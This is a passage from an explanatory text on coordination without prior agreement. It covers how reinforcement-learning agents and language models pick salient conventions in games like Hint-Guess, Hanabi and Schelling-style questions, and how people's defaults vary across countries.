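The agents did about as well as the students, since a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three games. Because the agents had trained without human data, this is good evidence that a suitable network can discover a convention people use. But the sample was small, and the experiment did not test whether people would understand hints from the agents, only whether the agents could interpret human hints.

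People also made the most important choice, which was which group of agents to test. Ma and colleagues tested only agents that match like with like, a group they had already identified as human-like. An agent that matches unlike with unlike would probably have done worse than chance with the same students. If the two groups were equally common, a designer who picked one training run at random would have had only about an even chance of getting a good partner.

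Correcting this would take very little human data. If a person held an exact copy of the target and showed it, that one game would be strong evidence for matching like with like. An agent likewise needed only a few observations to learn which side of the road a group used.

### Can the reward choose between the conventions?

Designers could also try to avoid human data by training several agents and keeping the one with the best self-play score. In the main game, this would usually favour matching like with like, which scored 0.82, over matching unlike with unlike, which scored 0.72. When both players held the same seven cards, the hinter could always show an exact copy of the target, and the gap widened to 1.00 against 0.67.

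In another version, the reward gave no such help. Each player held three cards, each marked only with a number from 0 to 19. When the network received every number as a separate symbol, cross-play scores averaged only 0.36. Ma and colleagues then encoded the numbers with sine and cosine waves, which lets a network detect how close two numbers are. The agents again split into two groups, which scored 0.92 and 0.93 in cross-play.

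Both groups sorted the cards in each hand. One matched them in the same order, smallest with smallest, and the other in reverse order. With hands of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, their codes were:

| Hint | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

Both codes use a 2 to mean 3, even though the guesser holds a 2. Many people would probably take a 2 to mean 2, but a player who always chose the closest number would have no hint for 4. Ma and colleagues did not test this version with people, so we don't know whether even the same-order agents would be good partners for humans.

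The change of code also shows that an agent can use only the similarities its input contains. It can connect the hat and the fruit by colour only if someone includes colour in both descriptions. For it to connect "kiki" with a jagged shape, the designer would have to describe sounds and shapes in a way that makes these two similar, or provide data from which the agent could learn the connection.

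## Do language models find the same options salient as people do?

A large language model learns many such connections from text. It is trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. People write "heads or tails" far more often than "tails or heads", they write about going out on Saturday night, and they put an x on treasure maps. To predict their text well, a model has to learn these associations, including the one between an x and buried treasure that the eye-tracking algorithm lacked.

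The model may still not choose what people would choose. Text seldom records what strangers pick from a list when they are paid to match each other's choices. A model may also respond to features that most people miss, such as which of five years is a prime number, or have its own tendencies to pick certain options.

### Describing a convention in words

An early method used a language model to interpret a convention that a person had already chosen. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, called it instructRL. A person describes in plain words how the agent should play, and the language model turns the description into a prior, a rough set of probabilities for the agent's actions. The agent then trains by self-play, normally choosing the action with the highest value of

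Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a | τ, instruction)

where Q is the expected future reward, p is the prior and λ sets how much the prior matters. The second step of piKL3 uses the same formula, with a clone of human players in place of the language model.

Hu and Sadigh first tried this in a game called Say-Select. Five numbered balls are each worth 1 point or −1 point. Alice sees the values and says a number, then Bob, who can't see them, either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1. Ordinary training finds many codes that score perfectly but would confuse a person. For instructRL, Hu and Sadigh gave a small language model, GPT-J, the sentence "I should select the same number as my partner". In all ten training runs, Bob learned to take the ball Alice named and to end the game when she repeated a number. The instruction did not mention repeats, but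 Bob could learn what they meant from the reward, because Alice has no reason to name a ball he has just taken while good ones remain.

In two-player Hanabi, they wrote one instruction to play cards that the partner hints by colour and another to play cards hinted by rank. They described the partner's last move to GPT-3.5 and asked whether the agent should make each possible reply. The prior favoured every reply for which "yes" was more likely than "no", but they ignored the exact probabilities, which contained irrelevant biases. After a rank hint about cards A and C, for example, GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 4% for playing card B but below 0.01% for card E.

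The agents learned to rely mainly on the type of hint in their instruction. Their average cross-play scores were 23.77 with the colour instruction and 23.78 with the rank instruction, compared with 23.77 for agents trained without one. Ten people then played one game with each of three agents:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost on lives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
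| Trained with an instruction the person had not seen | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Trained with an instruction the person had read | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

The test was small, but reading the instruction raised the average by almost 11 points. For people who had not read it, the instructed agents were no easier to play with than the ordinary one, so the benefit came from telling people the convention. Hu and Sadigh had chosen both conventions themselves. Their experiment therefore shows that a language model can help an agent follow a stated convention, but not that the model can identify the one people would expect.

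### Agreement among models

Later studies asked language models to choose for themselves. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put open questions, such as "name a city", to people and to 16 models. When both players tried to give the same answer, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When both tried to give different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

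Copies of a model can match without understanding human salience, because they usually give the same answer to the same question. Different models agreed with each other less often than copies did, but the pattern was the same. Ballestero and colleagues also told models either that their partner was an identical copy or that it was "another person". This changed what the models wrote about their partner but had little effect on the outcomes.

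Newer models also match their own copies well. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 smaller models with publicly available weights. On a scale where 0 is the result of the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best possible joint result, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the simple matching game, but only 0.47 to 0.60 when the players preferred different matches. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. These results are weaker evidence about salience because the researchers deliberately avoided tied payoffs, so the models could often match by choosing the option with the highest payoff.

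The order of the options can also produce agreement. In an example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Alpha over Beta because Alpha came first both in the alphabet and in the description. People lean towards the first option too, as the different answers to "Heads or Tails?" and "Tails or Heads?" showed. But relying on the listed order fails if each player sees the options in a different order.

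### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues compared models with people on the 28 questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, using the same picking, guessing and matching tasks. They tested more than 20 models. The main group was three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. They also tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model in the main group answered every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders.

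The table gives normalised coordination indices, where 1 is the chance level. Each family's score pools the answers of its large models. The cultural prompt told a model that it was in Nottingham or Amsterdam and asked it to choose as a person from there would:

| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, cultural prompt | Qwen, cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
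| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models agreed much more than people did when only picking, but trying to match raised their agreement less. In Nottingham, the index rose between picking and matching from 1.20 to 2.18 for people and from 2.21 to 2.50 for the Llama models. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models in the main group, people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham questions, both when guessing and when matching.

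Individual questions show what the models missed:

- **Times of the week:** People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night over options such as Monday morning and Friday lunchtime. The models split between two answers. With the cultural prompt, they nearly always chose Saturday night, and their index when matching rose to 4.74 out of a possible 5.
- **Places:** From Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida. The models tended to take whichever place came first in the list, and the cultural prompt didn't help.
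- **Prizes:** People who could "win" champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy mostly chose money. Models trying to match most often chose chocolate.
- **Years:** When guessing, most people chose 2000 from a list that also contained 1978, 1979, 1980 and 1981. The models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

Another prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the rest. The models then almost always chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. They scored 2.86 on the index when matching, nearly identical to the human score of 2.88, but the two groups had converged on different places. When choosing a prize with the same prompt, the models most often picked "nothing".

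Aharon and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to sort the answers by the four properties that Kraus and Rosenschein proposed. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B relied mostly on centrality, while people used uniqueness, centrality and extremeness. This is only rough evidence, because another language model classified the answers.

Longer reasoning did not clearly help. Aharon and colleagues ran both GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and agreement sometimes fell as effort rose. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. With the cultural prompt and high effort, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, and chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour.

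The cultural prompt had the clearest benefit, raising the pooled models' agreement to the human level or above. But the cultural prompt for matching also changed the partner, from another language model in the ordinary prompts to a person from the same city. Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that the partner's identity matters little by itself, but their models were answering different questions.

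### Agreement between models and people

A high index doesn't show which options a group agrees on, so Aharon and colleagues also mixed the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B and compared agreement in the mixed group with agreement among people alone. When the task was to match, adding the model lowered the index by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham questions. With the cultural prompt, the drops were 0.09 and 0.49.

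The size of the Nottingham loss implies that people and the model rarely matched. If the mixed group was half human, a random pair from it would be two people a quarter of the time, two copies of the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. The group's index was about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Suppose the copies agreed with each other only at the chance level of 1. The index x for a person paired with the model then satisfies

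1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × 1 + ½x

which gives x of about 1.03. A person and the model would therefore have matched at roughly the chance rate. If the copies agreed with each other more often than that, people and the model must have matched even less often.

GPT-oss-120B did much better in a bargaining game where the positions of objects suggested an answer. Two players sit at different squares of a board with several discs on it, and each assigns every disc to one of the players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose earns its value; otherwise both lose 20% of it. Aharon and colleagues paired the model with recorded choices by university students. Together, the two sides earned about 61 points over the set of games, compared with 51 for pairs of students. A simple program that assigned each disc to the nearer player achieved a total of 66 or 76, depending on which side it played. Students'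 choices also earned them more with the larger model, averaging 32 points with GPT-oss-120B and 19 with GPT-oss-20B.

### Two opposite "natural" conventions

A model may write that an option stands out even when none does. Hayler and colleagues showed this with the Cat and Dog game. In the game, Alice can tell Bob which animal she sees by removing a wall, for a safe score of 5, or she can risk using a light that has no agreed meaning. The researchers told the models that independently developed agents would have to coordinate without first agreeing on a convention.

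In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, so it guessed wrong. Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently enough to do well with copies of itself, but not with other models.

Most models weren't consistent when Hayler and colleagues asked each one for its move 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. In the rest of those runs, it always turned on the light, so its copy could not have learned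 anything from the light either.

Hayler and colleagues also translated the game into German. The rules and rewards stayed the same, so a player who reasoned only from the structure of the game would play the same way in both languages. Several models played differently in German. Qwen3-14B, for example, removed the wall less often and more often ended the game for 1 point. Translation can also reverse a code based on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog", but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent that read the rules in English and one that read them in German could give the same signal opposite meanings.

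Tests of three newer models show how often each one, playing Alice, removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

They used the light in nearly all other cases. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but it hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. These results do not cover Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the newer models that wrote some of the Hanabi and Yokai policies described earlier.

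### When a label competes with the payoff

Hayler and colleagues designed the Semantic Selection game, in which two players try to pull the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Other-Play agents would use the difference in payoff and ignore the arrow if the arrow were not part of the game's description.

Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write policies for this game as code: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher payoff here and in a similar game. The others switched between the arrow and the higher payoff, so policies from different models often failed to match.

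The experiment had no human players, so it cannot show which choice is more human-like. An agent with a human partner should choose whichever of the two levers most people choose, because the extra 0.01 hardly matters.

In a card game called Tiny Hanabi, language models' tendency to follow alphabetical and numerical order can help or hurt coordination. The first player holds a card numbered 1 or 2 and can signal it by playing A or C. If both players play B, they earn a safe 8 points. In one version, either way of matching the letters to the cards can earn 10 points every time. The models mostly used A for 1 and C for 2, and policies from different models averaged 9.53. In the original version, only the reverse matching earns 10 points every time. Some models still followed alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48, well below the safe 8.

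### Recognising similar cards

Hint-Guess is a better test of human-like associations because a player can show a card that resembles the target. Ma and colleagues' networks had split into agents that matched similar cards and agents that matched dissimilar ones. Hayler and colleagues tested four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the three simpler situations, the models always gave the hint that Ma and colleagues considered human-compatible, and their partners always guessed correctly. In the hardest situation, which combined similarity with reasoning by elimination, the models gave that hint 94% of the time and won 92% of the games.

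This suggests that language models can learn from text both that similarity matters and which way people use it. The evidence is limited, since each model gave only 12 hints per situation and all the partners were other language models. The models also failed in other deals where a person would probably have succeeded. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a 1C to indicate a 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast could see a 1C in its own hand, but it sorted both hands and chose the 2A because that card held the same place in its list as the shown 1C did in the other.

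The models did much worse when they had to write a complete policy as code. GPT-5.4 had given perfect hints when choosing one move at a time, but the program it wrote matched cards by their positions in sorted lists. A model can evidently recognise a human-like convention in one setting and fail to use it in another.

The same is true of conventions that players learn. In a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life, Gemini 3 Pro hinted the rank 1 to draw attention to a playable red 1, but the hint also picked out a useless yellow 1. This broke the Good Touch Principle, a well-known human convention that players hint only useful cards. GPT-5.2 followed the convention, assumed both cards were useful, and lost the game by playing the yellow 1. Describing conventions to a model can help, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player Hanabi.

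### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues also tried giving every agent the same short text on how to coordinate, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It plays the role of the general training method that designers may agree on in zero-shot coordination. Under their hand-written version, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different signalling code would work equally well and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

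In Cat and Dog, this solved the problem. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in every combination, five games each. Without the text, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. With it, every combination averaged exactly 5, because Alice always removed the wall. Examples of successful play from other games did not help as reliably. Across nine games played by copies of one model, the text reduced serious failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. When models wrote policies as code, the text helped mainly in Cat and Dog and in Semantic Selection, where they consistently chose the lever that paid 1.01.

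Hayler and colleagues then had a program propose and test many alternatives to the hand-written text. The winning version was about two-thirds shorter. Its instructions are to prefer actions that would make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with copies of itself, this version worked better than the hand-written one.

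The hand-written principles also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, players can learn a code from the early rounds and earn 10 points in each later round. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, although GPT-5.2 failed in 16% of games. With the principles, both models always took the safe 5 points in each round and scored 50.

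In another game, two players had to cross a fragile bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it for more than one turn. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% when it was given the principles, which told it not to assume which player should go first. Some pairs never crossed because each player kept waiting for the other to go first.

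## What should an agent do when its partners have different defaults?

Given the same options, people in different countries do not always make the same choice, so an agent that learned its defaults from one group may be a poor partner for another. Experiments have found some large differences between groups, but a person's country is often a weak predictor of their choice.

### How much do defaults vary between countries?

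In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) ran online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly in India and the United States. Two players each chose one of three ways to divide some money. The first gave them 30 cents each, and the other two gave one player 50 cents and the other 20. If they chose different divisions, they got nothing.

The equal split is unique, because swapping the players turns one unequal split into the other. Players who chose at random between the two unequal splits would match half the time and earn 17.5 cents on average, so an agent that treats equivalent options equally would choose 30 cents each. Most participants also chose the equal split. But according to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a summary from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, players in India were more likely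 than Americans to choose an unequal split, sometimes even the one that gave them less. Jackson explained that a player who expects the partner to go for 50 cents may settle for 20 rather than end up with nothing. An agent should also settle for 20 cents if its partner is more than one and a half times as likely to go for 50 cents as to choose the equal split.

Differences also appear when every match pays the same. In *Collectivism-individualism*, Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020) gave 93 Israeli and 95 Chinese students boards with circles and squares. Each student tried to assign every circle to a square the same way as a partner from their own university. Both groups matched 52% of the time on average over ten boards, but on one fully symmetric board, the Israeli students matched 74% of the time and the Chinese students 49%, which is about the chance rate. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest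 that Israelis tend to favour positions on the right. If that board had two likely answers, a matching rate of 74% means that about 85% of the Israeli students gave the same one. An agent that always gave that answer would match most Israeli students but only about half of the Chinese students.

The Chinese students matched more often on seven of the ten boards, but the two groups had equal averages, which do not support Mizrahi and colleagues' conclusion that the Chinese students were better coordinators. The results are clearer evidence that each group found different boards easy.

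The most varied group of participants gives weaker evidence of cultural differences. Abitbol (2009), in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, put versions of Schelling's questions to 199 people from 45 countries, all members of an online community for viewers of TED talks:

| Most common answer in Schelling's trials | Schelling's respondents | Abitbol's participants |
|---|---|---|
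| Divide $100 equally | 88% | 83% |
| Heads | 86% | 69% |
| $1,000,000 | 29% | 26% |
| Meet at noon | Nearly all | 30% |
| Upper left square of the grid | 59% | 18% |
| Meet at the bridge on the map | 88% | 25% |

Abitbol's participants agreed less about times and places than Schelling's did, but the cultural groups did not clearly favour different answers. Of nine tests for such differences, only the one for the meeting time was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and one such result in nine could easily be due to chance. Telling some participants that their partner came from another culture made no significant difference either. However, the groups were small, everyone spoke English, and nobody was paid. The lack of payment and the changes in wording could also explain part of the drop in agreement since Schelling's trials.

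### When both sides adjust

Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games*, tested whether people who know that a partner comes from another country coordinate better by trying to allow for it. They recruited 40 residents of the United States and 40 of the United Kingdom to play ten games. In each game, players chose one of three words and won £0.10 for a match. The lists were chosen so that the most common word in American books differed from the most common word in British books. Among "paprika", "curry" and "chili", for example, "chili" was the most common in American books and "curry" in British books.

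Some participants learned which country their partner lived in, and others learned nothing. This changed which words they chose:

| What participants knew about their partner | Chose their own country's word | Chose the other country's word | Chose the third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the same country | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Nothing | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Lives in the other country | 31% | 41% | 29% |

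Participants with a partner in the other country shifted towards that country's word, which would have been sensible if their partners hadn't shifted too. An American who switched to "curry" could be paired with a Briton who had switched to "chili". Sontuoso and Bhatia estimate that such pairs would match 37% of the time, compared with 38% if they knew nothing about each other and 33% if they chose at random. Americans who knew their partner was American would match 55% of the time, and Britons who knew their partner was British would match 43% of the time.

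Jackson and Xing found the opposite mistake. Indian and American players each expected the other group to choose as their own did. An agent can avoid both mistakes if only one side adjusts. For example, its designer could tell people that the agent will follow their own country's habits, so they have no reason to change their choice.

Word counts alone would not have been enough for the designer to decide which word the agent should choose. Over the whole experiment, US residents chose the American word 47% of the time and the British word 23%. UK residents also chose the American word slightly more often, 39% to 35%. An agent that always chose the American word would therefore have been the better partner for both groups. However, some UK residents knew their partner was American, so this might not hold among people who expect a British partner.

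A partner's nationality can also affect how much risk people take. In *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, Camera, Gilmore and colleagues (2024) studied the Stag Hunt, a game in which a risky action pays more than the safe one if both players take it, but less if only one does. American participants, especially women, took the risky action more often when their partner was Chinese, while Chinese men took it less often when their partner was American.

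### Whose choices should the agent follow?

An agent could try to match the people who will use it, the people in its training data, or the particular person it is playing with. If it knows nothing about the person, the average match rate from always choosing option i is

w₁h₁ᵢ + w₂h₂ᵢ + … 

where w₁ is the share of the agent's games that will be with people from group 1, and h₁ᵢ is the share of that group who choose option i. Training data can supply the h values, but the weights should come from the people who will use the agent. A group that produced most of the recordings may account for few of the games.

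Reweighting works only if the data include the partner's group. Hanabi agents trained on games from Board Game Arena did well with casual players but worse with experts, who had played relatively few of those games. A language model can fill some gaps, but Aharon and colleagues found that models fail on questions where salience depends on subtle cultural context. Telling a model which city its partner comes from often helped.

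Nationality is also a crude way to group people. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes a coordination experiment with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages in one Indian state. The findings suggest that people from different cultures in the same area can disagree about whether a loss caused by the other player is an insult.

Mizrahi and colleagues' data suggest that personal habits can be more informative than nationality. They measured how often each student followed three rules, such as assigning each circle to the nearest square. These habits alone explained 89.8% of the variation in how often students matched others in their group. Adding the student's country raised this to 90.3%. The comparison is biased towards habits, since the researchers measured them in largely the same games whose results they were predicting. Still, students from the same country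 clearly differed. About 28% of the Israelis consistently prioritised the nearest square, 37% consistently prioritised dividing the circles equally, and 13% followed no rule.

An agent can use personal information about its partner even if its policy is fixed before play. The policy can specify one choice for people who read from right to left and another for people who read from left to right, or it can have the agent ask which Hanabi conventions a player knows. How much this helps depends on what the agent would otherwise do, as three examples with invented numbers show.

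### A red lever among ten equal ones

Suppose an agent and its partner each pull one of ten levers, one of which is red, and score 1 for matching on any lever. If the partner picks at random, every lever gives the agent a 10% chance of a match, so the agent loses nothing by pulling the red one.

The agent gains by pulling red even if only a few partners favour it. Suppose 20% of partners are people who pull red with probability 0.7, and the rest pick at random. The agent then matches its partner 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22% of the time by pulling red, but only 10% of the time by picking at random.

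An agent that pulls red can do worse than one that picks at random if its partners avoid red, perhaps because they associate it with danger. But picking at random matches any partner only 10% of the time, so pulling red can lower the agent's average score by at most 0.1 per game.

### When an unmarked lever pays 0.9

Following the red mark becomes riskier if one of the unmarked levers pays 0.9, because Other-Play agents choose that lever. Suppose a share p of partners are people, who pull red with probability s and the 0.9 lever with probability u. The remaining partners are agents that always pull the 0.9 lever. The expected rewards are:

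- **Red lever:** ps
- **0.9 lever:** 0.9(pu + 1 − p)

Red is better when

p > 0.9/(s + 0.9 − 0.9u)

With s = 0.7 and u = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.63. If half the partners are people, the agent earns an average of 0.35 by choosing red or 0.54 by choosing the 0.9 lever. If 80% are people, it earns an average of 0.56 by choosing red or 0.32 by choosing the 0.9 lever.

The threshold depends heavily on how strongly people favour the mark:

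| People who pull red (s) | People who pull the 0.9 lever (u) | Share of human partners above which red is better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 51% |
| 70% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 40% | 87% |
| 40% | 50% | Red is never better |

If the agent knows whether its partner is a person, it can pull red with people and the 0.9 lever with other agents. With s = 0.7, u = 0.2 and equal numbers of people and agents, it would average 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80, more than the 0.54 it would average by always pulling the 0.9 lever.

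Without that knowledge, the best choice also depends on what other designers do. If all the agents in this mixed population pulled red, each would average 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, and none would gain by switching to the 0.9 lever. But if all the others pulled the 0.9 lever, a single agent's average would fall from 0.54 to 0.35 if it switched to red, so the designers would have to change together.

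### Two groups with different favourites

Now suppose that all the levers pay 1 again, and that one is red and another blue. Group A makes up 60% of partners, and its members pull red 80% of the time and blue 10% of the time. Group B makes up the other 40% and has the reverse preference. An agent that cannot tell the groups apart has these match rates:

| Agent's rule | With group A | With group B | Average |
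|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull red | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| Always pull blue | 10% | 80% | 38% |
| Pull red or blue with equal probability | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Following the larger group gives the highest average, and randomising between the two marks gives the best result for whichever group does worse. Randomising lowers the average by 7 percentage points but raises group B's match rate by 35. The average may matter most if a mismatch is a small nuisance, but a designer may be unwilling to let one group bear nearly all the risk if a mismatch means a collision.

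Unrepresentative data also does the most harm here. If most of the recorded choices came from group B, a designer who copied the most popular choice would pick blue and match only 38% of the time.

A clue about the partner's group, such as the language they use, can help both groups. If the clue is right with probability q for either group, an agent that follows it matches its partner 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) of the time. This is better on average than always pulling red only if q is above 0.6. Following a clue that is right 55% of the time would lower the average to 48.5%, although group B would still do much better than if the agent always pulled red.

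### Training with relabelled partners

If a game lasts for several moves, a designer can also prepare an agent for partners whose conventions are missing from the data. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, do this by training a best response to a set of partners that do not learn. For each training game, the program randomly draws a partner and one of the task's symmetries. It uses the symmetry to relabel the game for the learning agent, as in Other-Play, while the partner plays as usual.

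The agent trains with its available partners and with symmetric versions of them, which seem to the agent to have different conventions. If the only available partners drive on the left, for example, the agent also practices with mirror-image partners who drive on the right. Unlike in Other-Play, the partners keep their arbitrary conventions, and the agent learns to cope with them.

Hammond and colleagues first tested the method on ten equal levers. The agent and its partner played two rounds, and the agent saw the partner's first choice before the second round. Each partner had one lever that it always pulled. The agent trained with five partners, each with a different lever, and then played with partners whose levers covered all ten.

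An ordinary best response scored 1.2 in training, matching its partner one time in five in the first round, when it chose among the five levers it knew, and every time in the second. With the new partners it scored 0.6, because it matched one time in ten in the first round and recognised only half the levers in the second. With relabelling, the agent learned the general rule of copying its partner and scored 1.1 with both sets of partners.

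The agent's policy is still fixed before play, because it learned the rule in training and does not retrain during the game. The rule does not help in the first round, when the agent still matches one time in ten. It also relies on the partner repeating the same choice. If the partner copied too, the players would swap levers after a mismatch and fail again. The Americans and Britons could fail the same way if they switched to each other's words.

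In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues relabelled the colours. They trained agents with six partners from one method and tested them with agents they had not met. The table gives average scores:

| Training partners | Test partners | Ordinary best response | With relabelled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | Simplified Action Decoder | 13.09 | 15.40 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | Independent Q-learning | 15.22 | 16.71 |
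| Simplified Action Decoder | Other-Play | 15.69 | 17.72 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | Off-belief learning | 4.51 | 3.85 |
| Other-Play | Other-Play | 19.27 | 19.39 |

Relabelling helped most when the training partners had private colour codes. In the first row, it also cut the share of games lost from 39% to 28%. It made no significant difference when the training partners were Other-Play agents, because swapping colours barely changes how they play. A designer can check this before training by relabelling one agent in each pair and measuring how much the pair's score changes.

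The fourth row shows a drawback of preparing for every possible colour code. The agents had learned that a colour hint could provoke almost any response, so they gave fewer colour hints. This left off-belief agents with too little information, because they take colour hints literally and often wait to learn a card's colour before playing it.

Hammond and colleagues did not test their agents with people. Many people rely on the literal meaning of colour hints, so an agent that avoids such hints could be a worse partner for them. Relabelling also gives the agent equal practice with every version of a convention, including versions that nobody uses.

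A designer who knows some of people's defaults can limit shuffling to the options that people treat alike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of the ten levers is red, 70% of partners always pull it, and the other 30% each always pull one of the nine grey levers. The designer would shuffle the grey levers in training but leave the red one alone. The agent could then learn to pull red first and copy its partner in the second round, for an average score of 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. If the designer shuffled all ten levers, the agent would average 1.1.
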